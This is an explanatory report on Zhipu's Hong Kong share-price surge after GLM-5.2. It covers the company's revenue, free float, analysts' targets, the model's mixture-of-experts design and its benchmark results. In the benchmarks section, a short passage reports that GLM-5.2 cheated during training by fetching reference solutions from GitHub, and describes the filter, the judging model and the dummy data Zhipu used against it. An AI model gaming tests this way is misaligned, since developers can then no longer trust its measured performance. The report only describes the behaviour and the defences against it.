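# Zhipu's share-price surge after GLM-5.2 and Goldman Sachs' "Zhipu moment" thesis

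## Zhipu, its stock-market listing and the terms used to value it

Zhipu is a Beijing company that develops large language models, the systems behind chatbots and AI coding tools, and its shares trade in Hong Kong. After it released GLM-5.2 in June 2026, its share price rose until the company was briefly worth more than HK$1 trillion. In July, the American investment bank Goldman Sachs valued it at about $110 billion and argued that Chinese AI now competed on intelligence as well as cost. Later that month, the shares lost almost half their value in two trading days. The dispute is over whether the rise reflected a lasting change in what a Chinese model developer can earn, or mostly a shortage of shares to buy in a fashionable industry.

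Zhipu was set up in June 2019 and grew out of Tsinghua University in Beijing. KGI's *Zhipu AI (2513.HK)* (2026), a broker's briefing for investors, traces the founding team to the university's Knowledge Engineering Group (KEG) and lists Meituan, Alibaba, Tencent and state-owned funds among the backers. The founders, the holding vehicles they control and the staff share schemes act together as shareholders, and owned about 30% of the company when it listed.

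Zhipu is short for the company's Chinese name, which has not changed. In English, the company registered in 2025 as Knowledge Atlas Technology, the name on most of its stock-exchange filings. Its international brand, Z.ai, dates from the same year, according to Wikipedia's *Z.ai*, and later became its legal English name. The Hong Kong registrar confirmed the change on 8 July 2026, and the stock has traded under the short name "Z.AI" since 17 July, according to Z.AI Co., Ltd.'s *Change of the English Name of the Company* (2026). The stock code is still 2513.

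### What the company sells

Customers pay for Zhipu's GLM family of models in two ways. Some connect their software to a model that Zhipu runs in the cloud, through an API (application programming interface), and pay by the number of tokens, the small units of text that a model reads and writes. Programmers can instead subscribe to the GLM Coding Plan, which had more than 242,000 paying users according to Knowledge Atlas Technology's *Annual Results Announcement for the Year Ended 31 December 2025*.

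Other customers want the model on their own machines, usually to keep sensitive data in-house. Zhipu's engineers install it there and adapt it to the customer's work. KGI describes the main buyers as state-owned enterprises, government agencies, financial institutions and research institutes. *智谱股价大跌28.49%，市值蒸发1775亿* (孙, 2026) puts the number of institutional customers above 8,000.

These installations, which the company calls on-premises deployment, still brought in 74% of revenue in 2025. They make up every line of the table below except the first, which covers the API and the coding subscriptions.

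| Line of business | 2024 revenue (RMB million) | 2025 revenue (RMB million) | 2025 gross margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open platform and API | 48.5 | 190.4 | 18.9% |
| Enterprise agents (software that carries out multi-step tasks) | 47.5 | 165.7 | 52.3% |
| Enterprise general-purpose models | 214.5 | 365.7 | 47.0% |
| Technical services and other | 1.9 | 2.5 | 92.0% |
| Total | 312.4 | 724.3 | 41.0% |

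Gross margin is the share of revenue left after the direct costs of serving customers, such as computing power and installation staff. These costs exclude training the models. Zhipu's API business almost quadrupled in a year, but its gross margin was only 19%. As that business grew as a share of revenue and installations became more expensive to deliver, the company's overall gross margin fell from 56% to 41%.

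### Charging for an open-weight model

Zhipu publishes the weights of its flagship GLM models. Weights, or parameters, are the numbers set during a model's training, and anyone who has them can run the model without the developer's help. If the licence permits commercial use, a cloud company can download the weights and sell access to the same model.

This makes the price hard to maintain. Suppose a developer spends $100 million on training and expects to sell 100 trillion tokens before the model is out of date. Training then costs $1 per million tokens. If running the model costs another $1, the developer must charge $2 to break even. A rival host, which paid nothing for the training, can charge $1.10 and make a profit. A developer of a closed model, such as OpenAI or Anthropic, does not face rival hosts of its own model unless it chooses to share the weights.

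KGI compares an open model to buying a washing machine and a closed one to using a laundromat. The machine's owner pays for hardware and upkeep but no fee per wash. The comparison fits a bank or ministry with its own servers, but it leaves out third parties that download the free model and sell access to it for less than the developer charges. For a developer that depends on API fees, these competitors may be a bigger problem than customers who run the model themselves.

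Many customers have neither the hardware nor the engineers to run a large model, so the developer can still charge them for speed, reliability, support, early access to new versions, or a subscription built around a particular use. It can also charge for the labour of adapting and fine-tuning models on site. According to Dolphin Research's *Zhipu* (2026), Zhipu's installation business shifted towards this work as base models became much harder to charge for after the Chinese company DeepSeek's cheap models reached the market. The work needs people, and in the second half of 2025 revenue from installations rose 57% year on year while gross profit from them rose 5%.

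Zhipu had nevertheless raised its API prices by 83% between the end of 2025 and March 2026, and Knowledge Atlas Technology reported that demand still exceeded supply. A shortage of computing power may explain part of this, since rival hosts cannot undercut a developer if they also have no spare machines. It is much less clear how much pricing power Zhipu would keep if there were a glut of computing capacity.

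### The listing of 8 January 2026

Zhipu's shares began trading in Hong Kong on 8 January 2026. The Beijing government's *'Global LLM First–Mover' Goes to Beijing* (2026) called Zhipu the world's first listed company whose core business is general-purpose AI models. MiniMax, a Chinese competitor with the same core business, listed the next day.

The company sold 37,419,500 new shares at HK$116.20 each, raising HK$4.35 billion before costs, according to its share allotment notice, *發售價及配發結果公告* (Knowledge Atlas Technology, 2026). Members of the public applied for 1,159 times the number of shares initially reserved for them. After the sale, the company had 440.2 million shares, so the offer price valued it at about HK$51 billion, which Baker McKenzie (2026), the banks' law firm on the deal, converted to US$6.55 billion. In February the banks used their option to take another 5,612,900 shares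 at the same price, bringing the total raised to HK$5.0 billion and the share count to 445.8 million.

Eleven cornerstone investors took 69% of the original offer. A cornerstone investor agrees before the sale to buy a set amount at the offer price and not to sell for a time, and in return it gets a guaranteed allocation. The group included the insurer Taikang Life and several fund managers, but by far the largest investor was a fund that took 32% of the offer and had close ties to an existing shareholder.

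The period in which a holder may not sell is a lock-up. The cornerstones' lock-up ran to 7 July 2026. Chinese law barred everyone who had owned shares before the listing, together 91.5% of the company, from selling until 7 January 2027. What remains after subtracting such holdings is the free float, the shares that people can actually trade. For Zhipu the sum is short: of the 43.0 million shares sold in January and February, the cornerstones held 25.7 million, which left about 17.4 million, or 3.9% of the company. (Hong Kong's rules also set a minimum "public float", 10% in Zhipu's case according to Knowledge Atlas Technology's *Monthly Return for Equity Issuer and Hong Kong Depositary Receipts* (2026), but that measure can count outside investors' shares that are still under lock-up.)

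A small free float can exaggerate changes in a company's market value, which is the latest share price multiplied by all the shares, including those that nobody may sell. Suppose a company has 100 shares priced at HK$10, of which only 4 can trade. Its market value is HK$1,000. If a buyer pays HK$15 for one share, the market value rises to HK$1,500, although only HK$15 has changed hands. The holders of the other 96 shares might have been happy to sell at HK$12, but they weren't allowed to. That restriction does not make the price wrong, and a small float can exaggerate a fall just as easily. Before trading began, Knowledge Atlas Technology warned that even small trades could move its share price a great deal because so few holders owned so many of its shares.

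A listed company can raise more money through a share placement, a sale of new shares to selected investors at a fixed price, normally somewhat below the market price. If a company with 100 shares places 5 new ones at HK$9 when the market price is HK$10, it receives HK$45, and the earlier holders now own 100 of 105 shares, or about 95% of the business. Zhipu made such a placement in July 2026, at 13% below the previous day's close (Knowledge Atlas Technology, *Placing of New H Shares under General Mandate*, 2026).

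### The 2025 accounts and annual recurring revenue

The business that investors were pricing was small and lost a lot of money. Revenue in 2025 was RMB 724.3 million, about US$100 million and 132% more than in 2024. The net loss was RMB 4.72 billion, up from RMB 2.96 billion. (Some press reports give RMB 4.70 billion, which is the part that belongs to Zhipu's own shareholders and not to the minority owners of its subsidiaries.)

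Part of that loss was not money spent. Early investors had held the right to ask for their money back, so the company recorded their stakes as debt, and the growth of that debt added RMB 937 million to the loss. The listing turned the stakes into ordinary shares and ended the charge. Share-based pay added another RMB 558 million. Excluding these two items and the cost of the listing, Knowledge Atlas Technology reported an adjusted loss of RMB 3.18 billion. Research and development, which includes the computing power for training, cost almost exactly the same amount, more than four times revenue. The company ended the year with RMB 2.26 billion in cash, less than one year's adjusted loss, so it needed to raise money on the stock market fairly soon.

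Supporters of the stock tend to focus on annual recurring revenue (ARR) rather than annual revenue. ARR is usually the latest month's income from subscriptions and usage, multiplied by twelve. If a firm earns HK$1 million in January, HK$2 million in February, and so on up to HK$12 million in December, its revenue for the year is HK$78 million, but its ARR in December is HK$144 million. The revenue has already been earned, while the ARR is a projection that assumes monthly income won't fall below December's level.

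For a company growing this fast, last year's revenue is badly out of date, and ARR is a reasonable correction. But no accounting standard defines ARR, so each company decides what counts as recurring. API income is also less secure than income from yearly subscriptions, because customers who pay by the token can switch to another model within days. Revenue from one-off installations, which still made up most of Zhipu's sales in 2025, does not belong in ARR.

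The gap between ARR and annual revenue was already very wide in March 2026, when Zhipu's management put the ARR of its API business at $250 million, or about RMB 1.75 billion in Dolphin Research's conversion. That was nine times the business's 2025 revenue of RMB 190 million. If the company used the usual method of multiplying one month's revenue by twelve, that month brought in roughly RMB 146 million.

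### Price targets, ratings and discounted cash flow

Analysts at banks and brokers publish a price target and a rating for each stock they cover. The price target is an estimate of what one share should be worth, usually in twelve months. A Buy rating means the analyst expects an attractive return, and a Neutral rating means the expected return is too ordinary to recommend buying or selling. Goldman Sachs analysts rate each stock relative to the others they cover.

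A rating therefore depends on the current price as much as on the analyst's opinion of the company. If a share trades at HK$100 and the target is HK$105, the possible gain is 5% and the rating is probably Neutral. If the price falls to HK$70 and the target doesn't change, the possible gain is 50%, and the analyst may raise the rating to Buy without being any more optimistic about the business.

One common way to arrive at a target is a discounted cash flow calculation, or DCF. The analyst forecasts the cash that the business will produce each year, reduces each amount because it lies in the future and may never arrive, and adds up the results:

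$$V = \sum_{t=1}^{N} \frac{C_t}{(1+r)^t} + \frac{1}{(1+r)^N}\cdot\frac{C_N(1+g)}{r-g}$$

Here $V$ is the value of the business today, $C_t$ is the cash it produces in year $t$, and $N$ is the last year of the detailed forecast. The discount rate, $r$, is the yearly return that investors demand for waiting and bearing risk. The terminal growth rate, $g$, is the yearly rate at which cash is assumed to grow forever after year $N$, and it must be lower than $r$. To get a price per share, the analyst adds the cash the company holds to $V$, subtracts its debts and divides by the number of shares.

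The second term, the terminal value, makes up most of the value when profits are far away. For example, a business might produce nothing for four years, HK$100 million in the fifth, and 3% more each year after that. At a discount rate of 12%, it is worth about HK$706 million today, and 92% of that comes from the years after the forecast ends. At 10%, it is worth about HK$976 million, which is 38% more, and reasonable analysts could easily disagree by two percentage points on the discount rate.

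Zhipu is close to this invented case. In July 2026, KGI published forecasts, based partly on figures from the Swiss bank UBS, of adjusted losses through 2028, then a profit of RMB 30 million in 2029 and RMB 2.87 billion in 2030.

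## From the DeepSeek moment to the eve of GLM-5.2, January 2025 to early June 2026

Before 2026, investors mostly thought of Chinese AI models as cheap. That view dates from January 2025, when a model from DeepSeek, a start-up in Hangzhou, set off the largest one-day loss of market value that any American company had suffered. In the first half of 2026, Zhipu began raising its prices, and some analysts changed their minds about what a Chinese developer could charge.

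### DeepSeek's R1 and the sell-off of January 2025

DeepSeek's R1 is an open-weight reasoning model, so it works through a problem in writing before it answers. DeepSeek built it by improving V3, a general language model it had already trained, mainly through reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts many problems and training rewards the good attempts. According to *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), a first version reasoned well, but its output was hard to read and mixed Chinese with English. For R1, DeepSeek began with thousands of examples of readable reasoning, then alternated reinforcement learning with training on ordinary writing.

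Training DeepSeek's R1 cost $294,000, on top of about $6 million for its base model, V3, according to Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper*. The $294,000 covers only the last stage of training. The $6 million figure is disputed. The Decoder's *Deepseek says training its R1 model cost just $294,000* reports outside estimates for V3 ranging from tens of millions of dollars to several hundred million. DeepSeek did not publish the $294,000 figure until September 2025, so it cannot have caused the panic in January.

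On 27 January 2025, shares in Nvidia, the main supplier of AI chips, fell 17%. The company lost $589 billion in market value, more than twice the previous record of $279 billion, The Edge Singapore reported. Shares in Broadcom, another chip designer, fell over 19%, and the American-listed shares of the chipmaker TSMC fell more than 15%, according to Fortune (2025). Investors feared that the world would need far fewer chips if a good model needed so little computing power.

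That fear soon faded. The big American technology companies kept to their spending plans, and by 18 February Nvidia's shares were higher than just before the sell-off (The Japan Times, 2025). A year later they were up about 80% from their January low, according to Caixin's *Why ByteDance Matters More Than DeepSeek in the Global AI Race* (2026). The same article reports that Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, considered DeepSeek's cost advantage exaggerated.

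The other half of the story, that Chinese models were cheap to use, held up much better because anyone could check it against a price list. Ronald Keung, who heads the Asia internet team at Goldman Sachs' research division, gave the figures in an interview the firm published in the week of the sell-off. One Chinese model cost 14 cents per million input tokens, a single-digit percentage of the price of an equivalent American reasoning model, and the cost of running models in China had fallen by more than 95% in a year. Keung expected cheaper models to spread much faster, which was good news for companies that build applications or rent out computers.

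DeepSeek's low prices were bad for companies selling models. They pushed ByteDance, Tencent, Baidu and Alibaba to cut their own prices during 2025, according to AlgeriaTech. The idea that China's strength lay in cost also persisted. In mid-June 2026, Fortune (2026) still described a Chinese industry that competed through efficiency, openness and quick adoption rather than by trying to build the best model.

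### GLM-5 and the price rises of early 2026

JPMorgan began covering Zhipu on 9 February 2026, a month after the listing, with a Buy rating and a target of HK$400. According to Wallstreetcn's *China's AI Battle*, JPMorgan thought that models were becoming more alike and that most of the lasting profit in Chinese AI would go to Tencent and Alibaba, which already reach nearly every consumer and merchant. It saw a place for Zhipu in on-premises installations for customers that would rather not depend on an internet giant. It expected the API business to add to that growth, but also thought Zhipu would need about RMB 5 billion of outside funding in each of 2026 and 2027.

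Zhipu released GLM-5 two days later. Developers had been using it since 8 February under the name Pony Alpha on OpenRouter, a marketplace that offers many companies' models through one connection. On 12 February the shares closed 29% higher at HK$402 (Lv, 2026, *Zhipu's Stock Pops After Chinese AI Startup Upgrades Flagship Model*), passing the year-end target JPMorgan had set three days earlier. On 13 February they reached HK$492, a gain of around 120% for the week.

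GLM-5 explains only part of that gain. Judging by the figures, the shares had already risen roughly 40% between Monday and Wednesday, before Zhipu identified the model as its own. JPMorgan's report had just come out, and Zhipu had hired advisers for a second listing in Shanghai. Bloomberg's *Zhipu's 120% surge in HK highlights China's new AI market favorites* (2026) adds that thin trading may have exaggerated the move, as one would expect when under 4% of the company's shares were free to trade.

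GLM-5 nevertheless ranked first among open models on the benchmarking site Artificial Analysis. Zhipu described its practical programming as close to that of Claude Opus 4.5, then a recent model from the American company Anthropic. On SWE-bench Verified, a test of whether a model can fix real faults in software projects, GLM-5 scored 77.4%, ahead of Google's Gemini 3.0 Pro, according to the state broadcaster CGTN. The model was Zhipu's best argument for charging more, but it drew partly on DeepSeek's work on lowering prices. It used DeepSeek's sparse attention, a method that saves computing power by having the model attend to only part of a long text.

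Li and Cash (2026) reported in *Chinese AI startup Zhipu hikes prices for coding plan as demand rises* that Zhipu immediately raised the price of its GLM Coding Plan by at least 30% for new subscribers from 12 February, while existing ones kept their old rate. CGTN reported that the plan sold out anyway and that Zhipu had to limit purchases. In March the company added the Claw Plan, a subscription for running the popular open-source agent OpenClaw. The new plan cost 20% more than the Coding Plan and attracted 400,000 subscribers in 20 days.

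The figures that impressed analysts most came with the annual results on 31 March. Zhang Peng, Zhipu's chief executive, said that API calls had risen 400% in the first quarter despite the 83% increase in prices, Mo and Chen of Reuters reported. JPMorgan saw this growth at higher prices, in the middle of a price war, as direct proof of pricing power, Wallstreetcn's *Wall Street on KNOWLEDGE ATLAS Earnings* (2026) reports.

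"Proof" is too strong, because the headline percentages overstate how much income grew. If calls rose fivefold and each call cost 83% more, income should have grown about ninefold. Wallstreetcn puts the API business's ARR at only 3.4 times its end-2025 level in one passage and 6.4 times in another. Many of the new calls may have been short or come from subscribers on flat fees, or the price rises may have reached only some customers.

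There was also very little data. Zhipu's managers said on the results call that they had started raising prices, in several steps, only in February, which left them with half a quarter of evidence. The shortage of computing power, which also supported prices, began the same month, when OpenClaw set off a rush of demand. And Zhipu was raising prices from a low base. *Chinese AI Token Pricing Defies Price War Fears* (Zhang, 2026) quotes a UBS analyst who in late May still described Chinese token prices as "far below that of US peers".

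The managers explained it differently, according to Dolphin Research's *Zhipu (Trans)* (2026). They expected that simple chat would become nearly free, while customers with difficult work would pay for the best model available and care little about the price per token. They compared their approach with Anthropic's. They also estimated that an American developer earning $130,000 a year might spend about 5% of that on subscriptions to two or three top models at $200 a month each. The same share of a Chinese developer's $33,000 salary would be $138 a month, well above what Chinese companies charged.

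This shows what Chinese developers might be able to afford, but not what Zhipu can charge when it has competitors. A customer willing to pay $138 will pay $20 if another company offers an equally good model at that price. The argument holds only while Zhipu stays ahead, or while everyone is short of machines. Knowledge Atlas Technology made the same bet in its results announcement, where it wrote that the "upper bound of intelligence" determines pricing power. Goldman's later phrase, the "Zhipu moment", expresses an idea the company had been selling to investors since March.

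Zhipu's shares jumped as much as 35% on 1 April, according to Particle's *Zhipu Reports 132% Revenue Growth and Wider Losses in First Post-IPO Results*, and JPMorgan raised its price target from HK$800 to HK$950, more than double its target seven weeks earlier. A week later Zhipu released a new version, GLM-5.1, and raised prices by another 8–17%.

JPMorgan's target depended almost entirely on one distant year. The bank forecast an adjusted profit of RMB 20.4 billion in 2030, valued the company at 30 times that, and discounted the result to the end of 2026 at 15% a year:

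$$\frac{30 \times 20.36}{1.15^{4}} \approx \text{RMB } 349 \text{ billion}$$

At that day's exchange rate, that comes to roughly HK$890 for each of the 445.8 million shares, close to the HK$950 target. The profit forecast was about seven times the one KGI later published in July for the same year. Morgan Stanley also recommended the stock after the March results, but its discounted cash flow calculation gave HK$560. Wallstreetcn called the two banks' judgments "highly consistent", although one target was 70% above the other.

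### Two opinions at Goldman Sachs, April and May 2026

DeepSeek released a preview of its next major model, V4, on 24 April. Goldman's Asia internet team responded with a note the same day, less than three months before the bank began covering Zhipu. In *Navigating China Internet*, Keung, Kong and colleagues (2026) called V4 a continuation of DeepSeek's focus on "computing efficiency" and open source. Most of their evidence concerned savings. On a million-token text, the larger version of V4 needed 27% of the computation per token and 10% of the working memory that its predecessor had used. DeepSeek expected to cut prices significantly in the second half of the year, once Huawei could supply enough of its new Ascend 950 chips.

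Keung and colleagues wrote that pricing power for DeepSeek's competitors would depend on how reliably a model completes coding and other tasks, and on whether it handles images, sound and video as well as text. Zhipu qualified on reliability, and they noted that GLM was "highly ranked" in coding. For handling images, sound and video, they named ByteDance, Alibaba and MiniMax.

Part of the July argument was already in the note, but only as one remark, and the note's message was different. Goldman's favourite part of the Chinese internet sector was cloud computing and data centres, which earn money from heavy AI use whichever model wins. The team again argued from efficiency when it used MiniMax to illustrate the strengths of independent developers, estimating that the company kept a 40% gross margin on its text API at very competitive prices. Zhipu was worth $53 billion at the time, about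 eight times its value at listing, and MiniMax was worth $31 billion.

A more senior Goldman analyst doubted that Chinese models threatened the American leaders at all. Sheridan, co-head of the bank's technology, media and telecoms research, told a Goldman conference in Hong Kong on 18 May that US companies would beat low-cost Chinese models by investing so heavily in infrastructure that their own tokens became cheaper. Asia Business Daily's *Chinese AI Models Cannot Defeat U.S. Big Tech* reports Sheridan's argument that lower costs would increase demand for agents, and that American firms already led in the most valuable work and among large companies. Sheridan had not seen Chinese open models spread on a massive scale in Western markets. Wall Street's worries about them had peaked with DeepSeek and then subsided as American models improved and their makers' revenue grew.

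Developers on OpenRouter, however, moved towards Chinese models, whose share of use there rose from about 1% in 2024 to over 60% in May 2026, according to GMT8 Press. OpenRouter attracts people who like to compare models and prices, and large companies often buy directly from a developer or a cloud provider, so its figures are weak evidence about the corporate market that Sheridan had in mind. In the same article, Ali Ghodsi, head of the data company Databricks, said businesses were using a cheap open model for most work and turning to OpenAI or Anthropic when it failed. That arrangement gives open models wide use but leaves the best-paid tasks to the American companies.

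Sheridan's timing is harder to reconcile with the conclusion. He expected demand for computing power to exceed supply even in the second half of 2027. If so, the shortage would support prices for some time, and Zhipu could keep raising its own. Zhipu also earns most of its revenue in China, where Anthropic does not offer its coding product. Sheridan could be right about Western markets while Zhipu still gained pricing power at home, although a company confined to its home market would be worth much less than its most enthusiastic investors assumed.

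### The fortnight before the release

By the end of May those investors had pushed the price to a record HK$1,993. Caixin's *China AI Developer Zhipu Hits Record $112 Billion Valuation* (2026) dates the record to the last days of the month and puts the gain since the January listing at nearly 1,600%. Zhipu had therefore reached about the valuation Goldman would give it in July before GLM-5.2's general release.

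The shares then fell 45% from their high, closing at HK$1,097 on Friday 12 June. MiniMax lost slightly more over the same fortnight, while the Hang Seng Tech Index, which both companies joined on 8 June, was down only 8.4% over a month. Caixin's *AI Stocks Zhipu, MiniMax Slide as Lock-Up Expirations Near* (2026) links the fall to the approaching end of the cornerstone investors' lock-ups. Those investors held more Zhipu shares than the entire existing free float and had paid about a tenth of the current price. Other possible causes were also largely unrelated to the quality of Zhipu's models. Technology shares were weak worldwide, and brokers saw money moving towards very large new listings such as SpaceX, which went public that same Friday.

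Analysts covering Zhipu were more optimistic than the market. GMT8 Press' *Maguire* (2026) reported that Macquarie left its target of HK$1,221.40 unchanged after the release. GMT8 Press' *CMB International* (2026) reported that CMB International, a Hong Kong broker, began coverage on 12 June with a Buy rating and a target of HK$1,503.90, 37% above that day's close. CMB International cited Zhipu's models and research, its skill at spotting commercial uses, and its many institutional clients, for whom it could tailor products.

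CMB International also cited a forecast by the consultancy Frost & Sullivan that revenue from large language models in China would grow from RMB 5.3 billion in 2024 to RMB 101.1 billion in 2030. Zhipu had 6.6% of the market in 2024. In its spring forecast, JPMorgan projected that Zhipu's revenue alone would reach RMB 98.8 billion in 2030, almost as much as Frost & Sullivan expected for the entire Chinese industry. Zhipu could reach that figure only if it earned most of its revenue abroad or the industry grew far faster than Frost & Sullivan expected.

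## GLM-5.2: what was released in June 2026 and how capable it was

GLM-5.2 is a text-only language model that Zhipu built mainly for long programming jobs. Sources date its release to 13, 16 or 17 June 2026 because Zhipu released it in stages. *GLM-5.2 is probably the most powerful text-only open weights LLM* (Willison, 2026) reports that subscribers to the GLM Coding Plan got it on Saturday 13 June and that anyone could download the weights from Tuesday 16 June. Zhipu's announcement of the open weights, reproduced in TestingCatalog's *ICYMI* (2026), is also dated 16 June. The third date probably comes from Zhipu's longer article, *GLM-5.2* (2026), published on the model-sharing site Hugging Face on 17 June. Hong Kong investors had a full trading day, Monday 15 June, to react before the weights were out.

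Zhipu released GLM-5.2 under the MIT licence, which lets anyone use, change and resell the model as long as they keep the copyright notice. The model card, *GLM-5.2-FP8*, states that there are "no regional limits". *Top Agentic Performance, Low Cost*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, reports that the US government limited two Anthropic models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, to American citizens the day before GLM-5.2 came out, and that Anthropic had suspended Fable 5.

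The licence also let other companies host the model. Artificial Analysis' *GLM-5.2 is the new leading open weights model* (2026) listed eight that were selling access on the day the weights were released. The next day, Willison found nine providers on OpenRouter, almost all charging the same price as Zhipu, $1.40 per million input tokens and $4.40 per million output tokens. One day is too short to show whether competition would lower prices, and hosts that were short of machines had little reason to charge less.

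### How the design lowers the cost of an answer

GLM-5.2 is a mixture-of-experts model with 744 billion parameters, the same type and size as Zhipu's February model, GLM-5. Zhipu refers readers to the earlier model's technical report, *GLM-5* (2026), for the basic design. Most layers contain many small sub-networks, called experts, and a router sends each token to only a few of them. GLM-5 has 256 of these experts in a layer. Eight of them process each token, along with one shared expert that processes every token, according to the chip research firm SemiAnalysis. About 40 billion parameters are active at a time, including the parts that always run.

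A network does roughly two arithmetic operations per active parameter for each token. If all of GLM-5.2's parameters were active, each token would need about 1.49 trillion operations. With 40 billion active, it needs far fewer:

$$\frac{2 \times 40 \text{ billion}}{2 \times 744 \text{ billion}} = \frac{80 \text{ billion}}{1{,}488 \text{ billion}} \approx 5.4\%$$

The saving is in computation, not in storage. The router may pick any expert for the next token, so all of them have to sit in memory. Even in a compressed format with one byte per parameter, that takes about 750 gigabytes, which means a server with several expensive chips. A host with thousands of customers can spread that cost over all of them, while a bank running its own copy for a few hundred employees cannot. (Some listings give 753 billion parameters. The difference is about the size of one layer, so they probably count an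 extra layer that the model uses to draft text.)

This sum leaves out attention, the step in which a model relates each new token to the earlier ones. Ordinary attention compares each token with all those before it, so a text five times as long needs about 25 times as many comparisons. GLM-5.2 accepts up to one million tokens, five times as many as GLM-5.1, and ordinary attention would have needed a very large amount of computation at that length.

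GLM-5 already used DeepSeek's sparse attention to avoid most of these comparisons. A small component called an indexer quickly scores each earlier token for relevance, and the model applies full attention only to the highest-scoring ones. *GLM-5* reports a saving of 1.5 to 2 times for long texts. In four tests on texts of about 128,000 tokens, the sparse version scored higher than the ordinary one twice, tied once and scored lower once, so it seems to have lost little accuracy at that length.

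At a million tokens, however, the indexer itself becomes the main expense, because it still has to score every earlier token in every layer. GLM-5.2 runs it once for every four layers and reuses the selection in the other three. Zhipu reports that this cuts the computation per token by a factor of 2.9 at the full length. If the whole saving comes from skipping three-quarters of the indexer's work, the share of computation that the indexer used to take, $x$, follows from

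$$\frac{1}{1-\tfrac{3}{4}x} = 2.9, \qquad x \approx 0.87$$

So about 87% of the work at that length had gone into selecting which tokens to attend to. The share is much smaller for short texts, so the change helps little with brief questions.

GLM-5.2 also generates text faster. The extra drafting layer predicts the next several tokens, and the full network checks them together instead of producing one token at a time. The network accepts 5.47 tokens per check on average, up from 4.56 in GLM-5.1, according to *Top Agentic Performance, Low Cost*. A 1,000-token answer therefore takes about 183 passes through the full network instead of 219.

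A model with cheaper tokens can still cost more per task, though, if it uses more of them. In Artificial Analysis's tests, GLM-5.2 wrote 43,000 tokens per task, including 37,000 for reasoning, while GLM-5.1 wrote 26,000. Zhipu kept its API prices about the same, so the cost per task rose from $0.25 to $0.46. Output accounts for $0.19 of the $0.46, and most of the rest is presumably text that the model reads during the task.

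| Model | Output tokens per task | Cost per task | Intelligence Index |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | 43,000 | $0.46 | 51 |
| MiniMax-M3 | 24,000 | $0.18 | 44 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 37,000 | $0.05 | 44 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 35,000 | $0.31 | 43 |

GLM-5.2 was the most expensive of the leading open models, at about nine times DeepSeek's cost per task. It was still the cheapest at its level of performance, and its token prices were far below those of GPT-5.5 ($5 for input and $30 for output) and Claude Opus 4.8 ($5 and $25). Investors may be more interested in the 84% rise in what a customer paid per task while list prices stayed the same. Some of that increase covered the extra computation, so it was not all profit.

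Customers could avoid part of the increase by choosing High, the lower of GLM-5.2's two levels of reasoning effort. The Decoder's *Zhipu AI's GLM-5.2 closes in on closed-source leaders in coding marathons* reports that High gets nearly the full coding performance with far fewer tokens. But the other level, Max, is the default, according to Zhipu's code repository, *GLM-5.2 & GLM-5.1 & GLM-5*.

### The leaderboards and Zhipu's own tests

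The results that drew the most attention came from both independent testers and Zhipu itself. Artificial Analysis published the first two scores below, *Top Agentic Performance, Low Cost* reports the next two, and Zhipu's model card lists the last two.

| Test | What it measures | Who ran it | GLM-5.2 | Other models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intelligence Index v4.1 | Nine tests combined, including reasoning, coding and agent work | Artificial Analysis | 51 | Opus 4.8: 56; GPT-5.5: 55; next open models: 44 |
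| GDPval-AA v2 | Practical work by agents, graded by AI models | Artificial Analysis | 1,524 | GPT-5.5: 1,514; MiniMax-M3: 1,418 |
| Code Arena WebDev | Front-end web development, ranked by human votes | Arena | 1,593 | Fable 5: 1,654 |
| AA-Briefcase | Spreadsheets, presentations and memos | Artificial Analysis | 1,266 | Fable 5: 1,587; Opus 4.8: 1,356 |
| FrontierSWE | Long software-engineering projects | Proximal | 74.4 | Opus 4.8: 75.1; GPT-5.5: 72.6; DeepSeek V4 Pro: 29.0 |
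| Terminal-Bench 2.1 | Jobs carried out through a computer's command line | Zhipu | 81.0 | Opus 4.8: 85; GPT-5.5: 84; DeepSeek V4 Pro: 64 |

The four-digit scores are Elo ratings, a system that comes from chess. On the usual scale, a model rated $d$ points above another should win this share of their direct comparisons:

$$P = \frac{1}{1+10^{-d/400}}$$

GLM-5.2 led GPT-5.5 by ten points on GDPval-AA, which is effectively a tie because it means GLM-5.2 would win about 51% of the time. It came second on Code Arena to Fable 5, whose web pages voters would prefer in about 59% of comparisons. That is a respectable result, particularly for a model that cannot view an image of the page it has built. On AA-Briefcase, which covers business documents, GLM-5.2 placed third, far behind Fable 5, which would win 86% of the time.

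GLM-5.2's rank also depended on which models were compared. *Top Agentic Performance, Low Cost* ranks it third on the Intelligence Index among "currently available" models, a group that appears to exclude the suspended Fable 5.

Terminal-Bench scores vary with the test set-up. Artificial Analysis measured GLM-5.2 at 78%, three points below Zhipu's figure. When Zhipu compared the scores each model achieved with the best reported agent software, GLM-5.2 rose to 82.7%, Opus 4.8 fell to 78.9% and GPT-5.5 came first with 83.4%. A difference of two or three points on this test is therefore weak evidence that one model is better than another.

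Zhipu's model card also shows GLM-5.2 well behind competing models on some tests. On NL2Repo, where a model builds a whole code repository from a written description, GLM-5.2 scored 48.9 and Opus 4.8 scored 69.7. On DeepSWE, another programming test, GLM-5.2 scored 46.2, compared with 58 for Opus 4.8 and 70 for GPT-5.5. That was still a large improvement on GLM-5.1, which scored 18.

Coding scores also call for caution because GLM-5.2 cheated more often than GLM-5.1 during training, for instance by fetching reference solutions from the code-hosting site GitHub. According to *Top Agentic Performance, Low Cost*, Zhipu countered this by using a filter to flag suspicious actions and a second language model to judge them, and by feeding GLM-5.2 dummy data when it tried a shortcut. Zhipu also cut off internet access for DeepSWE and one other coding test, so copying cannot explain those scores.

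### The assessment by CAISI

The most careful outside test came from the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology. CAISI (2026) completed its assessment on 8 July and published it on 17 July. It downloaded the weights and ran GLM-5.2 on its own servers, so it tested the publicly available model rather than Zhipu's paid service. To check its set-up, it reproduced Zhipu's published scores on two tests.

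CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) ranks GLM-5.2 as "probably the most capable" of the open-weight models available at its release. It puts the model close to OpenAI's GPT-5.2 (December 2025) in overall ability and close to Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) in cybersecurity. CAISI did not calculate a lag from these comparisons, but the dates imply one of roughly six months overall and four months in cybersecurity. CAISI's earlier evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro put that model about eight months behind the frontier.

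To compare models overall, CAISI used item response theory, a method from the design of school exams. It gives each model $i$ an ability, $\theta_i$, and each question $j$ a difficulty, $\delta_j$, and assumes that the chance of a correct answer depends only on the gap between them:

$$p_{ij} = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(\theta_i-\delta_j)}}$$

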